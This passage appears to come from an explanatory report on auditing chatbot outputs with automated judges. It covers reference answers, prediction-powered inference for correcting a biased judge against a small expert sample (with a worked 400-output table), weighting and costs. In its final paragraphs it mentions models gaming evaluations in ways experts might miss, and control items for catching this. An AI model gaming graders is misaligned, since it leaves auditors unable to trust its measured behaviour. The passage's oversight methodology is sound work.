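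A correct reference answer solves much of the problem, and an expert does not always have to write it. Judges given GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct reached an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for judges given human-written answers to the same questions. The checking is essential because a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

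Reference answers save the most money when many outputs answer the same question. An outside auditor who asks six chatbots the same 100 questions every day can pay experts to write 100 answers once, then have an automated judge grade the chatbots' outputs against them. In a random sample of real conversations, almost every question is different, so an expert who writes a reference answer for each one has already done most of the work of grading the output.

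### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An auditor can still use an imperfect judge by measuring its errors on some of the same outputs. The judge grades everything, experts grade a random sample without seeing its verdicts, and the auditor corrects the judge's average by the average difference between the two:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) in the expert sample

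A flag counts as 1 and a clear output as 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. The judge can be biased, because the second term removes its average error.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs, and experts grade a random 400 of them:

| | Experts flag | Experts clear |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 36 | 20 |
| Judge clears | 4 | 340 |

The difference is +1 for the 4 outputs that only the experts flagged, −1 for the 20 that only the judge flagged, and 0 for the rest. The average is (4 − 20) / 400 = −4 percentage points, so the estimated rate is 12% − 4% = 8%.

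The experts flagged 40 of the 400 outputs, so without the judge the estimate would have been 10%. The judge flagged 14% of the sample but only 12% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many suspicious ones. The correction adjusts for this and also reduces the margin of error (at 95% confidence) from about 2.9 percentage points to 2.5.

That is a modest gain, and a worse judge can make the estimate less precise. The correction helps only if the differences between the experts' and the judge's grades vary less than the experts' grades do. In the 293 solutions that Ren and colleagues' experts graded, the differences varied slightly more, with a variance of 0.245 against 0.228 for the experts' grades. If those solutions had been a random sample, the simple formula would have given a noisier estimate than the experts' grades alone.

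An auditor can avoid this by giving the judge less weight:

estimated rate = experts' rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

This is the same formula as before when *w* = 1, and it doesn't use the judge's grades when *w* = 0. For the judge in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the best weight would be about 0.46. With that weight and a very large number of automated grades, 300 expert grades would be worth about as much as 377 without the judge. At $100 a grade, the judge would save less than $8,000.

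Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per *GDPval* task. If judging an output cost the same, judging 10,000 would cost $7,600, about the same as the saving. A cheaper or more accurate judge would be better value, as would one that also flagged suspicious outputs for experts to read. When gaming is rare, a random sample of 400 may contain only a few cases. The auditor can then draw separate random samples from the outputs the judge flagged and the ones it cleared, and weight the results as in the earlier example with a monitor.

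Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' grades as the truth, so it can't detect gaming that the experts miss. To detect that gaming, the auditor still needs control items or later outcomes. The auditor also needs new expert grades for each version of the model, because further training can change how often the judge is wrong.
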